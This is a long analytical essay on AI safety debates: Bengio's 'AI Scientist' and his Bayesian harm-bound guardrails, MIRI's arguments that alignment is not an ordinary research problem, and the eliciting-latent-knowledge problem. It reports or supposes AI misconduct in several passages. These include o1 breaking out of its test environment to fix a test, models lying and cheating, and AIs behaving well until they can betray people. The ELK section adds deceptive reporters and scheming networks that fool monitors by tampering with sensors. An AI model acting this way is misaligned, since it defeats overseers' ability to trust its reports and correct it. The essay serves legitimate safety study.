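Bengio later rewrote the essay, accepting much of this. In the first version, he said it would be safe to use the machine both to model observations and to answer any question about them. In the revised version, he separated these jobs, keeping the name "AI Scientist" for the network that generates theories. He called the network that answers questions the "AI Agent", because a user can ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. Given the goal and a stream of measurements, it can direct one action after another. Bengio now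 called only the theory-generating network "the safest kind of AI". He compared it to a pure physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment, and suggested that it could publish its theories in pieces like scientific papers.

The revision gives up some of the original promise, since a network that only writes theories would be much less useful to the hospital than one that answers questions. It also adds a way to use the theories to estimate whether an agent's next action would cause serious harm. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom had considered something similar for oracles: the oracle refuses to answer if it predicts that answering would lead to a catastrophe.

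### The replies of 2023

Readers of the LessWrong copy quickly raised the concern that the AI scientist could be run in a loop to make an agent. One agreed with Bengio that AI development should stop at machines that answer questions, since they would bring most of the benefits with much less risk, but thought that the remaining step to an agent "seems tiny" and might only require connecting the scientist to something like Auto-GPT. The reader liked the comparison with human cloning, which people have mostly refrained from despite knowing roughly how to do it. But unlike cloning, building agents does not disgust people and could be enormously profitable.

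Another commenter imagined a rogue agent that was not very capable. If it could get access to an AI scientist, it would only need to know what to ask. Even without access, it could use dangerous discoveries people had already made with the scientist's help. The commenter expected a ban on executives to be extremely hard to enforce and to threaten people's freedom to use their own computers, but thought that a successful ban acceptable to people of all political views was one of the most promising practical ideas anyone had offered.

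The commenter who placed Bengio where Karnofsky had been ten years earlier was right about the designs. But Bengio had gone further than Karnofsky, because he already expected people to want agents and proposed to stop them by law. Karnofsky had expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI.

Roman Leventov, an independent researcher of ethics and AI safety, wrote the annotated reply to Bengio's essay. He worried less about the loop than about the people asking the questions. Bengio wanted machines to do the science and people to make the moral judgments, but Leventov thought that people, including scientists, were often bad at making them. He therefore wanted to turn ethics into a science and delegate that to AI too. He argued that a machine that surpassed people in both science and ethics might as well be an agent, and would probably do better than people using a tool.

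This asks much more of alignment than Bengio's proposal does. A machine that decides what is good is an odd remedy for human failings if nobody yet knows how to give a machine good goals. Someone replying to Leventov also objected that he had confused the problem of keeping a machine from going wrong by itself with that of keeping bad people from misusing it. An idea that solved the first problem would be worth promoting even if it did nothing about the second. Bengio had said in the essay that ill-intentioned people would remain a political problem.

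The best defense of the proposal in the LessWrong thread was that tool AI could be temporary. People could use it to work out how to align agents, so a ban on agents would have to hold only until then. Karnofsky had made the same suggestion in 2012, when he predicted that a tool might make all earlier work on friendly AI obsolete. The defense partly answers Gwern's argument, because even if the pressure to build agents always prevails eventually, it may not do so within five years. One reader replied that researchers might well solve the technical problem, but most aligned agents would then serve somebody in particular.

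It also matters who asks the tool about alignment and what they do with the answer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later sketched what would happen without strong controls. A few sensible people ask the AI scientist whether their plan for a superintelligence would end in disaster, and drop the plan if the answer is yes. Many others ask only how to build one. A third group decides it must build one before the reckless people do, and goes ahead with its best plan even though the AI scientist gives that plan an 88.5 percent chance of failing. The AI scientist works perfectly in this scenario, but the third group's behavior is the hardest to prevent because its members know the odds and still have a reason to go on.

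### The market for agents

Gwern's economic prediction has come true. At Davos in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026), Bengio said companies were putting their resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and he called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". A year later he said he had expected agents to improve and that they had done so exponentially. He worried that they would become harder to predict and understand as they became more autonomous.

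In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the same development to argue against the idea of tool AI. They argue that companies make AIs into agents because customers want them, and that training AIs to be effective also makes them more agentic, even when nobody asks for it. Their example is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason through hard problems, which broke out of its test environment to repair a test that wasn't working. This revives Gwern's argument about learning, which GPT-3 had not supported, because OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding success as well as having it predict text.

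These arguments suggest that few people would be content to use an AI scientist as Bengio intended, though they don't show that it would be unsafe if used that way. By the spring of 2026, Wiblin was saying that the world's demand for agents had until recently been the biggest practical objection to Bengio's plan, and Bengio had begun to extend the design to agents.

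## Is alignment an ordinary research problem?

Besides objecting to the design of Bengio's AI scientist, longtime researchers complained more broadly that the newly concerned scientists accept that alignment is unsolved but assume that more money, time and talent will solve it like an ordinary research problem. MIRI's writers think ordinary research methods depend on conditions that alignment doesn't meet, and that people who rely on those methods will probably get everyone killed.

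### A third of the budget

The clearest statement of the scientists' approach is the 2024 paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 others. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which they called comparable to spending on AI's capabilities. In the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the paper, co-author Jan Brauner complained that the AI world was pushing capabilities further and further, "with safety and ethics as an afterthought". If safety's share of budgets was similar to its share of publications, which was 1 to 3 percent, the proposal would raise it to at least eleven times its current level.

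The authors thought reliably safe AI would require breakthroughs on several problems. Researchers would have to supervise systems that can produce false but convincing answers, make them behave predictably in new situations, and understand their inner workings. They would also have to build in the values of the many populations AI will affect, and prepare for failures so far seen only in theory or the laboratory, such as a system taking control of its own rewards. To manage the remaining risk, the authors wanted better tests for dangerous abilities and for a system's tendency to use them, better estimates of the risk to society, and defenses against people who attack others with AI.

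Much of this would be familiar to MIRI. Bengio and colleagues write that rewards usually fail to capture what designers want, and that a system may pursue the wrong goal in situations its training didn't cover. They don't expect larger models to solve these problems automatically. They think some may need "leaps of progress" and admit they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time. If it can't, they want governments to take extreme measures against developers who cut corners.

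So the complaint exaggerates how confident the scientists are. They argue that few people have worked on these problems, so more research may make progress. That is a reasonable belief about most neglected problems, but MIRI's writers deny that it is a safe assumption about alignment.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky gave the most detailed version of their case in his list of June 2022. He thought alignment was possible, and he would have accepted a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, researchers could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months, because the ideas that work might be simple. His analogy was to neural networks, most of which for decades passed signals between layers through a fairly complicated function that made deep networks hard to train. Researchers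 eventually did much better with one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Yudkowsky expected people to face the first dangerous AI with only alignment methods comparable to the old function.

Researchers usually find better ideas by trying worse ones. But once an AI can kill everyone, nobody gets to learn from a bad enough mistake in aligning it. Suppose a plan works only if ten ideas are all right, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being right. The plan then has about a 35 percent chance of working. An ordinary engineering team could replace the part that failed and try again, but a team with only one try has about a 65 percent chance of disaster.

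The first example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in 1976. The lander's engineers knew no technician could reach it, so they made it able to receive new software from Earth. When its battery began to weaken after six years, controllers sent an update to improve the charging. The update overwrote the data that kept the antenna pointed at Earth, and NASA never regained contact.

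Yudkowsky also expected five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within about two years of the first, so a careful leading developer could not simply wait.

Researchers who share Christiano's view doubt that the critical moment will arrive so suddenly. They expect that no project will get far ahead of the others, and that AIs will misbehave many times, and perhaps cause some smaller disasters, before any AI could destroy the world. If they are right, alignment is still hard but much more like other engineering.

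### From weak systems to strong ones

The value of those early failures depends on whether their lessons carry over to stronger systems. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay written mainly by Bensinger, compares an AI with no real chance of taking over to a person who is given power in a board game and knows you are watching. The game won't show you whether that person would abuse great power. Testing the AI has much the same problem, because behaving well until a chance comes along is an obvious strategy.

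Yudkowsky thought many problems would not appear in weaker systems. For example, he expected that only very capable AIs would make themselves look more aligned than they are. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of the others will appear later. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. But they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them in a weak system, and find remedies that still worked in a strong one.

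In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies with OceanGate, which took paying customers down to the wreck of the Titanic. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes how OceanGate answered doubts about its carbon-fiber hull by pointing to the sensors that monitored it. In January 2018, its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that the hull could fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. The company fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at OceanGate recognized this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble and then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

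OceanGate had the right measurement but did not know what it meant, and someone watching an AI deceive a tester is in much the same position. The comparison is weaker in that outside experts understood the danger well enough to warn OceanGate. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this difference and think it makes AI's position worse, because nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI might fail. It also means we can't learn from OceanGate how hard such a theory would be to develop. Bengio and colleagues want to fund better tests and a better understanding of what goes on inside AIs, among other things.

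### The analogy with evolution

MIRI also argues that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals, even when they know what they want. This problem is called inner misalignment, and one reader had wanted Bengio's second essay to discuss it. MIRI cites Hinton's reply to a 60 Minutes interviewer who told him that people had designed these systems. Hinton said that people had designed only the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution."

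MIRI takes the comparison further. Natural selection favored genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who care about other things, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than about copying their genes. They like such food because their ancestors who ate it tended to have more surviving children. Those tastes were a good guide to nourishment until people invented foods like ice cream. People also enjoy sex and use contraception. Selection favored one simple outcome for a very long time, but the minds it produced still had other goals, and those goals stopped matching that outcome once people became clever enough to change their surroundings.

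On this argument, training could do the same to an AI, because several different goals may lead to the rewarded behavior during training. An AI might try to help people, for instance, or only to get their approval, and the difference would matter once it could get approval by deceiving them. Yudkowsky added that the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. If an AI misunderstands steel, its bridges will fall down and further training will correct it, but an AI that understands steel can build excellent bridges for a terrible purpose. He therefore expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment would.

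Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope, and Soares answered with this analogy. It has probably drawn more criticism than any other part of the book's argument.

The best-known critic is Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who studies how people form values and how AIs might do so in a similar way. Pope (2023) wrote in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that we can learn "roughly nothing" from evolution about how hard it is to align AI. Evolution could not adjust a person's values directly. It could only shape the brain's learning process and reward circuits, and could not intervene as the person grew up. Pope compared this to getting a plane to a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of its fuselage before takeoff. Our ancestors also had no concept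 of genetic fitness, so they could not have learned to value it. Training, by contrast, keeps changing an AI's values as it learns, and an AI that has read what people write will have a concept of human values.

Pope had a simpler explanation for why people like ice cream. They eat it, their brains reward them, and they want more. He concluded that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions, though he admitted this would not be easy, since developers often don't know exactly what their reward systems reward. A forum commenter asked whether his proposal was then just to use the correct reward, and pointed out that a taste for nourishing food and a taste for sugar and fat would have looked the same in a world without ice cream. To tell them apart, a trainer would have to know in advance that the difference would matter.

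Pope's objection seriously weakens the analogy. Evolution and AI training differ so much that we can't infer from the human case how far an AI's goals will stray, let alone that they will almost certainly be fatal. But the commenter's point doesn't depend on evolution, because under any training method, rewards can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same behavior in every situation the trainers try.

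After the book came out, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposed comparing gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a network a little at a time, to breeding rather than natural selection. Boudry and Friederich also think of AI development this way. The comparison is more hopeful, but breeders, like trainers, select on the behavior they see.

Yudkowsky also used human history as evidence that an AI's abilities might grow suddenly without its alignment keeping up, which forum writers call a "sharp left turn". People went from the first farms to modern technology in a tiny fraction of the time it took them to evolve. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this happened because people became able to pass on much of what they had learned, most of which had previously died with them. AI developers have never had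 this problem, because they put their computing power into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of short ones that each start from nothing. If he is right, AIs already benefit from what made human progress so sudden.

### Alchemy and crash programs

Yudkowsky and Soares think the study of alignment is about where chemistry was when people called it alchemy, so AI companies' half a dozen plans could all fail for the same reason. If each plan had an independent 10 percent chance of working, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one would succeed. But the chances aren't independent if the people making the plans all lack the same knowledge. Half a dozen alchemists in the year 1100 with plans for turning lead into gold would all have failed for that reason.

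This is why MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash program would save us. Researchers competing for the money would have strong incentives to exaggerate, even to themselves. The people in charge would have to recognize a good plan among many bad ones, and be willing to reject every plan if all of them were bad. MIRI thinks that too few experts could do this, and that the work might take several generations.

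In 2022 Yudkowsky had been blunter about outsiders, writing that nobody could pay "legible geniuses from other fields" 5 million dollars each and expect great work on alignment, because many had made their names in fields where good results were easy to recognize. He described a familiar cycle in which a bright-eyed young scientist takes on a hard problem, ignores the cynical veterans, fails, and becomes a cynical veteran. He thought nobody would survive to complete the cycle with superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio, who had not yet raised the alarm, were no longer young and were used to working on unpopular ideas, but they had been able to test their neural networks by running them.

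Forum critics replied that people often build things before they understand them. One pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that intelligence would emerge from a neural network just because the network resembled a brain, and that neural networks had since advanced a long way without much theory. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had called the resemblance a bad argument but hadn't claimed that networks could never work, and that he had been right to think it dangerous to build a mind nobody understands. Another critic brought up the Wright brothers, who tested designs in a wind tunnel and copied their method of steering from birds. These examples show that a young field can succeed without a mature theory, but they don't answer the argument about one critical try, because the Wright brothers could crash a glider and build another.

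In July 2023, OpenAI started a team to align superintelligence and admitted that its existing methods would not be enough. It disbanded the team ten months later, after several resignations, and the team's leader, Jan Leike, said the company had severely underfunded it. MIRI cites this as a sign that AI companies are not serious. But the episode also supports the complaint by Bengio and colleagues, since a team without enough resources can't show what a properly funded one would achieve.

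### Ordinary engineering and its limits

Pope comes closest to defending the view that MIRI attributes to the scientists. In March 2023 he put the chance of doom at around 5 percent and expected most future difficulties to be "ordinary engineering challenges". Researchers had already tried many methods that sound alarming, such as letting networks edit themselves or design their own learning procedures. Most did not work very well, and those that did were usually compatible with existing alignment methods. One alarming-sounding method, in which a model repeatedly rewrites the data for its own further training, was the basis of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic used to align its models.

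Pope also thought AIs would be more like people than Yudkowsky supposed. Yudkowsky had pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that developers use only a few methods of learning and that most of their data comes from human writing, so the minds they can build are a small and rather human part of that sphere.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to align future AIs, agrees with some of this but draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models have mostly been as nice as they seem because they learned to behave by imitating human text, and people who write kindly are seldom planning to betray the reader.

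Some invented numbers make Byrnes's explanation easier to follow. Suppose 60 percent of a new model's behavior is nice and stays nice, 5 percent is nice only until it has an opportunity to betray someone, and 35 percent is rude or incoherent. Trainers then reward niceness until the rude and incoherent behavior is gone. They can't distinguish the two nice kinds, so these grow to about 92 and 8 percent, still a ratio of 12 to 1. That good ratio comes entirely from the human text. When trainers then reward the model for results, such as solving problems with checkable answers, they favor whatever works, including cheating. Byrnes expects this to make the ratio worse, and cites reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

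This is a serious problem for Pope's argument. He made it when the best systems learned mainly by predicting text, with a little training by reward, and developers have since relied much more on reward. Byrnes expects the first truly dangerous AIs to go further and learn their behavior entirely from rewards, as he thinks people do, but without the social instincts that make most people care about one another. He thinks these AIs will be ruthless unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough, and he finds it bizarre that so many researchers put the chance of doom below about 50 percent.

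Yet Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He says evolution had to shape people's behavior through innate drives, while programmers will be able to write an AI's drives themselves, though nobody yet knows what to write. He also thinks an AI could care about how it acts as well as about results, much as a person can want to be a good friend without looking for loopholes. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never denied this, and Byrnes added a note saying he might have misread Yudkowsky. Byrnes also thinks people could survive with an AI whose values were imperfect, such as one that wanted to hand its power to a human institution.

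Byrnes concludes "let's get to work", so he does regard alignment as a research problem, but he doubts that much of the research on today's models will help with the AIs he fears. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied that human feedback, tools for examining a model's inner workings, and methods for controlling untrusted AIs should all transfer fairly directly. If Greenblatt is right, spending a third of the world's AI research budget on safety could make AI much safer, but the choice of which research to fund matters much more if Byrnes is right.

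### How likely is catastrophe?

The book convinced some readers that AI is dangerous but not that disaster is certain. In a 2025 blog post named after the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Aaronson recalls that he and most of his fellow computer scientists considered Yudkowsky's worries comically premature in 2008. He now thinks anyone who accepts even a quarter of the book should want governments to be more cautious, but he is much less confident of doom than its authors are. He doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence, and he suspects practical obstacles would slow down the scenario in which self-replicating machines cover the earth within days.

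A reader told Aaronson that the early worriers had accomplished nothing significant with their ten-year head start, because most useful alignment work requires an actual AI. Aaronson agreed that in 2008 he could not see what the worriers wanted him to do. He said their requests were now straightforward, such as more safety regulation and more alignment research. He had moved toward MIRI's view of the danger, but his remedy was much closer to that of Bengio and colleagues.

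Other reviewers were less impressed. Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), responding to claims that their AI company's work will destroy the world, complained that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence.

Scott Alexander collected several people's probabilities in a March 2023 essay, which the SSC Podcast (2023) released as audio. The table combines some of these with later figures that MIRI quotes and with estimates from Christiano, Pope and MIRI itself.

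| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | June 2022 | about 20% | people losing control of the future to misaligned AI |
| Aaronson | listed March 2023 | 2% | AI catastrophe, as listed by Alexander |
| Pope | March 2023 | around 5% | "doom" |
| Median machine learning researcher in a survey | listed March 2023 | 5–10% | AI catastrophe, as listed by Alexander |
| Average person working on alignment | listed March 2023 | about 30% | AI catastrophe, as listed by Alexander |
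| Leike | August 2023 | 10–90% | extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Hinton | April 2024 | over 50% | "the existential threat" |
| Hinton | by February 2025 | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years |
| MIRI's research leaders | 2025 | over 90% | extinction, if governments do not respond aggressively and soon |

These answers address different questions. One of Hinton's two figures has a 20-year limit and the other has none, so they don't contradict each other. Christiano estimated the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building human-level AI, which could happen with everyone still alive. He once objected to a tweet that presented this estimate as the chance of AI killing everyone.

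MIRI's figure is also conditional. The book's main claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, replying to a reviewer who called the authors overconfident, adds that they argue for that claim itself, not for a particular level of confidence in it. Someone could agree with MIRI that extinction is 90 percent likely if governments do little, but think there is an even chance that governments will act successfully. Their overall estimate would then be 45 percent, even though they agree completely with MIRI about how hard alignment is.

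Bengio's case for acting doesn't depend on any of these numbers being right. Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the burden of preparing, then preparing is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if that chance is only 5 percent, as Pope estimates, it could fall by much more than that. Bengio could therefore keep urging precaution in 2026, even though he had become more optimistic about avoiding a loss of control.

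The argument that uncertainty justifies funding the research is a good answer to someone who wants proof of danger before doing anything, but not much of an answer to MIRI. If research lowered the chance of extinction from 90 to 80 percent, it would be worth nearly any amount of money, and everyone would still probably die. The argument doesn't establish whether the research will be enough, or whether people should stop building more capable AI until they know.

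### A review of Anthropic's models

In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. This somewhat supports people who expect to learn from experience, because developers can still study AIs far more capable than those of 2023 and correct their mistakes. It is weak evidence against MIRI, because MIRI never expected AIs to cause a catastrophe before they were capable of causing one.

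METR's reason for agreeing supports MIRI's position more. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason would be weaker for more capable models, which developers are trying hard to build.

METR also judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Yudkowsky and Soares mean something close to this when they say that people can't yet read the warning signs. Bengio and colleagues raised the same problem in 2024, when they wrote that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, and asked for funding to improve the tests.

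METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company withheld from the public version. The scientists can cite this as a case of an outside reviewer finding a weakness before it caused a disaster, as happens in ordinary engineering. OceanGate also had such a warning, so a lot depends on how Anthropic responds before its models become more capable.

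## Bengio's bounds on harm and the objection about hidden knowledge

Because tests can't rule out danger, Bengio followed *AI Scientists* by looking for a way to calculate an upper limit on the probability that a particular action does harm. A guardrail, meaning a separate check on an agent, would calculate this limit before each action and block the action if the limit was too high. Longtime researchers mostly didn't dispute the mathematics, but they objected that nobody knows how to obtain the number it starts from, which is the probability of harm according to a theory that only a machine can read.

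### Why averaging isn't cautious enough

In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023), a talk to alignment researchers, Bengio described a robot facing two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has seen. In the first, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. In the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that has settled on the second theory goes left, which kills people if the first theory is true. A robot that keeps track of both theories goes right. Bengio complained that ordinary training tends to settle on one theory when many others fit the data just as well, so the network can be confidently wrong.

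Bengio's AI scientist already kept many theories and averaged their predictions. But he noted that the correct theory might be "alone in its gang" in predicting disaster, which would make the average estimate of risk too low. He credited Russell's book and the first paper on assistance games with inspiring the approach, though he wanted the machine to model human psychology and social norms instead of a reward function.

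*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the essay Bengio published in February 2024, proposed a stricter rule. The AI should refuse an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones and predicts harm, the rule will catch it. In symbols, the AI rejects action *a* in context *c* if it can find a theory H for which

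P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

where D is the data. The left side is the posterior of H multiplied by the probability of harm if H is true. Bengio imagined the theories as computer programs of any length, with a prior that halves for every extra bit, so a program ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely.

### The bound and an example

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned the essay's idea into theorems. Their most useful one looks only at a set of credible theories, S:

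P(harm | action, true theory, data) ≤ the largest value of P(harm | action, theory, data) for any theory in S

To form S, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if the theory's posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of that posterior and those of all higher-ranked theories. A smaller α lets in less probable theories.

Suppose three theories remain, and an agent proposes an action.

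| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 100% |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 9.1% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 1% |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the fourth column, about 0.028. If α is 5 percent, the guardrail keeps A and B, and the bound is 0.2. If α is 1 percent, it also keeps C, and the bound is 0.9. With a limit of 0.05, a guardrail that used the average would permit the action, while the cautious guardrail would block it at either value of α.

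The cautious guardrail is stricter only where the theories disagree, so lowering the limit on the average would not have the same effect. If all three theories put the probability of harm at 0.028, the average would be unchanged, but the bound would also be 0.028 and the cautious guardrail would allow the action.

In 1,000 decisions like the one in the table, the cautious guardrail would block every action. If the posteriors are accurate, about 28 of those actions would do harm and 972 would not. Blocking that many harmless actions is reasonable to prevent a pandemic but a terrible policy for preventing late deliveries.

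### What the theorems assume

Both of the paper's main theorems require a countable list of theories that includes the true one and gives it a prior above zero. The first also requires that the theories all differ and that the observations be independent draws from one unchanging source. Under those conditions, the posterior of the true theory converges to 1. After some finite amount of data, the guardrail can pick the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, which is B in the table, and the true probability of harm will be no higher than the probability under B. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

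The second theorem, the one with the set S, drops the requirement of independence and also loses the convergence result, so the true theory may never come to dominate. Bengio and colleagues prove instead that its posterior probably won't collapse. They show that 1 divided by this posterior never rises on average. A positive quantity with that property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So with at least 95 percent probability, the posterior of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior.

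The bound then holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's prior. If A, B and C began equally likely, setting α at 5 percent gives a guarantee of just under 85 percent, and setting it at 1 percent gives just under 97 percent. Real problems involve far more than three theories. If the true one started with a prior of one in a million, a 95 percent guarantee would require α to be below one in 20 million, and the guardrail would have to take some very strange theories into account.

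If the true theory is missing from the list, the guarantee no longer holds. In one of the paper's examples, one theory says a coin is biased toward heads and the other says it is equally biased toward tails, but the coin is actually fair. The posterior swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each wrong theory. Carey had found the same problem in assistance games.

Bengio knew that a missing theory was the serious danger. A network that has learned to give a theory almost no probability will almost never generate it, so training rarely corrects the mistake. He proposed having the network explore unlikely theories on purpose and making sure that it considers every theory people have already published. In his December talk, he had called the resulting guarantee slightly weaker, because the action might still be very dangerous, though no human would have foreseen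 the danger either.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent learned which arms paid well by pulling them, for up to 25 turns. If a payout went above a certain level, the machine exploded and the game ended. The best-paying arms were also the most dangerous. The researchers meant this to model a company whose profits conflict with safety.

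Over 10,000 games, the guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned very little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment confirms that the bound can make the agent safer by keeping it inactive, but no setting clearly beat averaging. The paper lists excessive caution first among its open problems.

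They also included a guardrail that was given the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have. Even with it, the agent often died when the limit was 0.1 per action, because small risks add up. Twenty-five actions with a 10 percent chance of disaster each give a 93 percent chance of at least one disaster. The limit of 0.05 in the example above would still allow a 72 percent chance over 25 actions. An AI that acts thousands of times a day would need a far lower limit, which would block more harmless actions.

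### Eliciting latent knowledge

A user reposted the February essay on LessWrong, where the main objection concerned the table column giving each theory's probability of harm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that almost all the interesting work was in finding out whether a theory implies harm, and that this was a very general version of a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

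Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its prediction model forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions, and its planner chooses a series whose forecast looks good to people. Some actions tamper with the cameras so they show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that picture, the model may well have to keep track of the tampering. In that sense it knows the diamond is gone, but this knowledge is somewhere in its internal numbers and doesn't appear in the picture.

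The natural remedy is to train a second network, a reporter, that reads those internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Trainers would use situations where people know the answer, but this could produce either of two kinds of reporter, for which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the standard names. A direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

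If people label 10,000 situations correctly, both reporters score 100 percent, so the scores don't favor the honest one. Adding harder situations can make this worse. Suppose tampering has fooled the people who labeled 100 of the 10,000. The human simulator predicts their mistakes and still scores 100 percent, while the direct translator scores 99. Training then favors the human simulator, which will deceive people in the situations where they most need help. Christiano's group believed that giving the labelers more time or AI assistance would probably not solve the problem, since some tampering would still fool them. The group wanted a way to penalize a reporter for how it arrives at its answers.

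Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* shows what living with a human simulator might be like. When someone asks the AI whether it is completely honest, it says yes, because the person is likely to believe that. When the person asks for a superintelligent insight, the AI says that their outgroup causes all problems, and the person is delighted.

This problem arises for every theory that Bengio's guardrail keeps. If a theory is a large network that predicts what sensors will record, no part of it is labeled "harm". Greenblatt considered this harder than the diamond case because the guardrail has to recognize every kind of bad outcome, including those that take years to appear. The later paper doesn't remove the difficulty, because Bengio and colleagues assume that each theory supplies a probability of harm and leave the process for generating data about harm to future work.

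### The defenders' replies

Bengio's essay answered this objection by proposing that the AI state its theories in a form people could read, or at least use concepts they could understand. He expected the prior to help by favoring theories that humans have already published, because the AI can describe one very briefly by citing the paper but has to spell out a completely new theory.

Greenblatt agreed that readable theories would solve the problem, and said he would be excited to see somebody produce them for a hard task, such as predicting the next word as well as the best black-box model. But he worried that researchers would work almost entirely on the probabilities instead. His Redwood colleague Fabien Roger also doubted that readability would come as a by-product, since large Bayesian networks are no easier to read than ordinary networks.

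To get around the problem, a defender in the thread proposed that the AI learn many plausible definitions of harm, rather than find the one correct definition, and act cautiously with respect to all of them. "The diamond is gone" and "a person would think the diamond is gone" would both be included, and the guardrail would block an action if it predicted harm under either definition. Bengio had suggested something similar in the essay. He wanted the AI to consider every plausible interpretation of harm in human culture, perhaps starting from a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He didn't want people to label examples of harm, because an AI could fit the labels too closely.

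The August paper works through how this might apply to tampering. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record it. While the sensors work, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the odds between them. The first time the sensors fail, the data favor the wrong theory, perhaps dramatically, because the data consist of what the sensors record. But if α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably have kept both theories up to that moment. If the correct theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This answers the diamond case, but only if the correct theory was on the list from the start and α is small.

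Greenblatt thought a small α would paralyze the AI. The list will include a theory that harm occurs whenever people wouldn't understand what is going on, and he didn't expect its posterior to be especially low. Suppose it is theory C in the table, with a posterior of 1 percent. A guardrail with α at 1 percent then blocks every action people don't understand, including the brilliant ones that were the reason for building the AI. Raising α to 5 percent excludes this theory, but also any correct theory with an equally low posterior.

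A former researcher at CHAI, Russell's center at Berkeley, added that caution across many possible goals was an old idea there, discussed in *Human Compatible*. The commenter thought an AI that allowed for every possible definition of harm would be safe but completely useless, and that choosing a good set of definitions seemed nearly as hard as finding the right one. Roger raised the possibility that the network itself was scheming. It might be cautious throughout training and then assign a low probability of harm to a catastrophic action. He asked what information could distinguish such a lie from a confident, correct answer that people can't check.

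Another commenter was less troubled by paralysis, because a powerful AI that can't take charge of a burning airplane can still invent technology and help design a safer successor. The commenter feared that the programmers would tire of an AI that did nothing and turn down its caution until it became useful, telling themselves that all the likely theories predicted no major harm. The theorems don't rule this out, because people choose α and the limit.

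Bengio returned to ELK in the design for an honest predictor that he discussed with Wiblin in 2026.

### Would a language model do as well?

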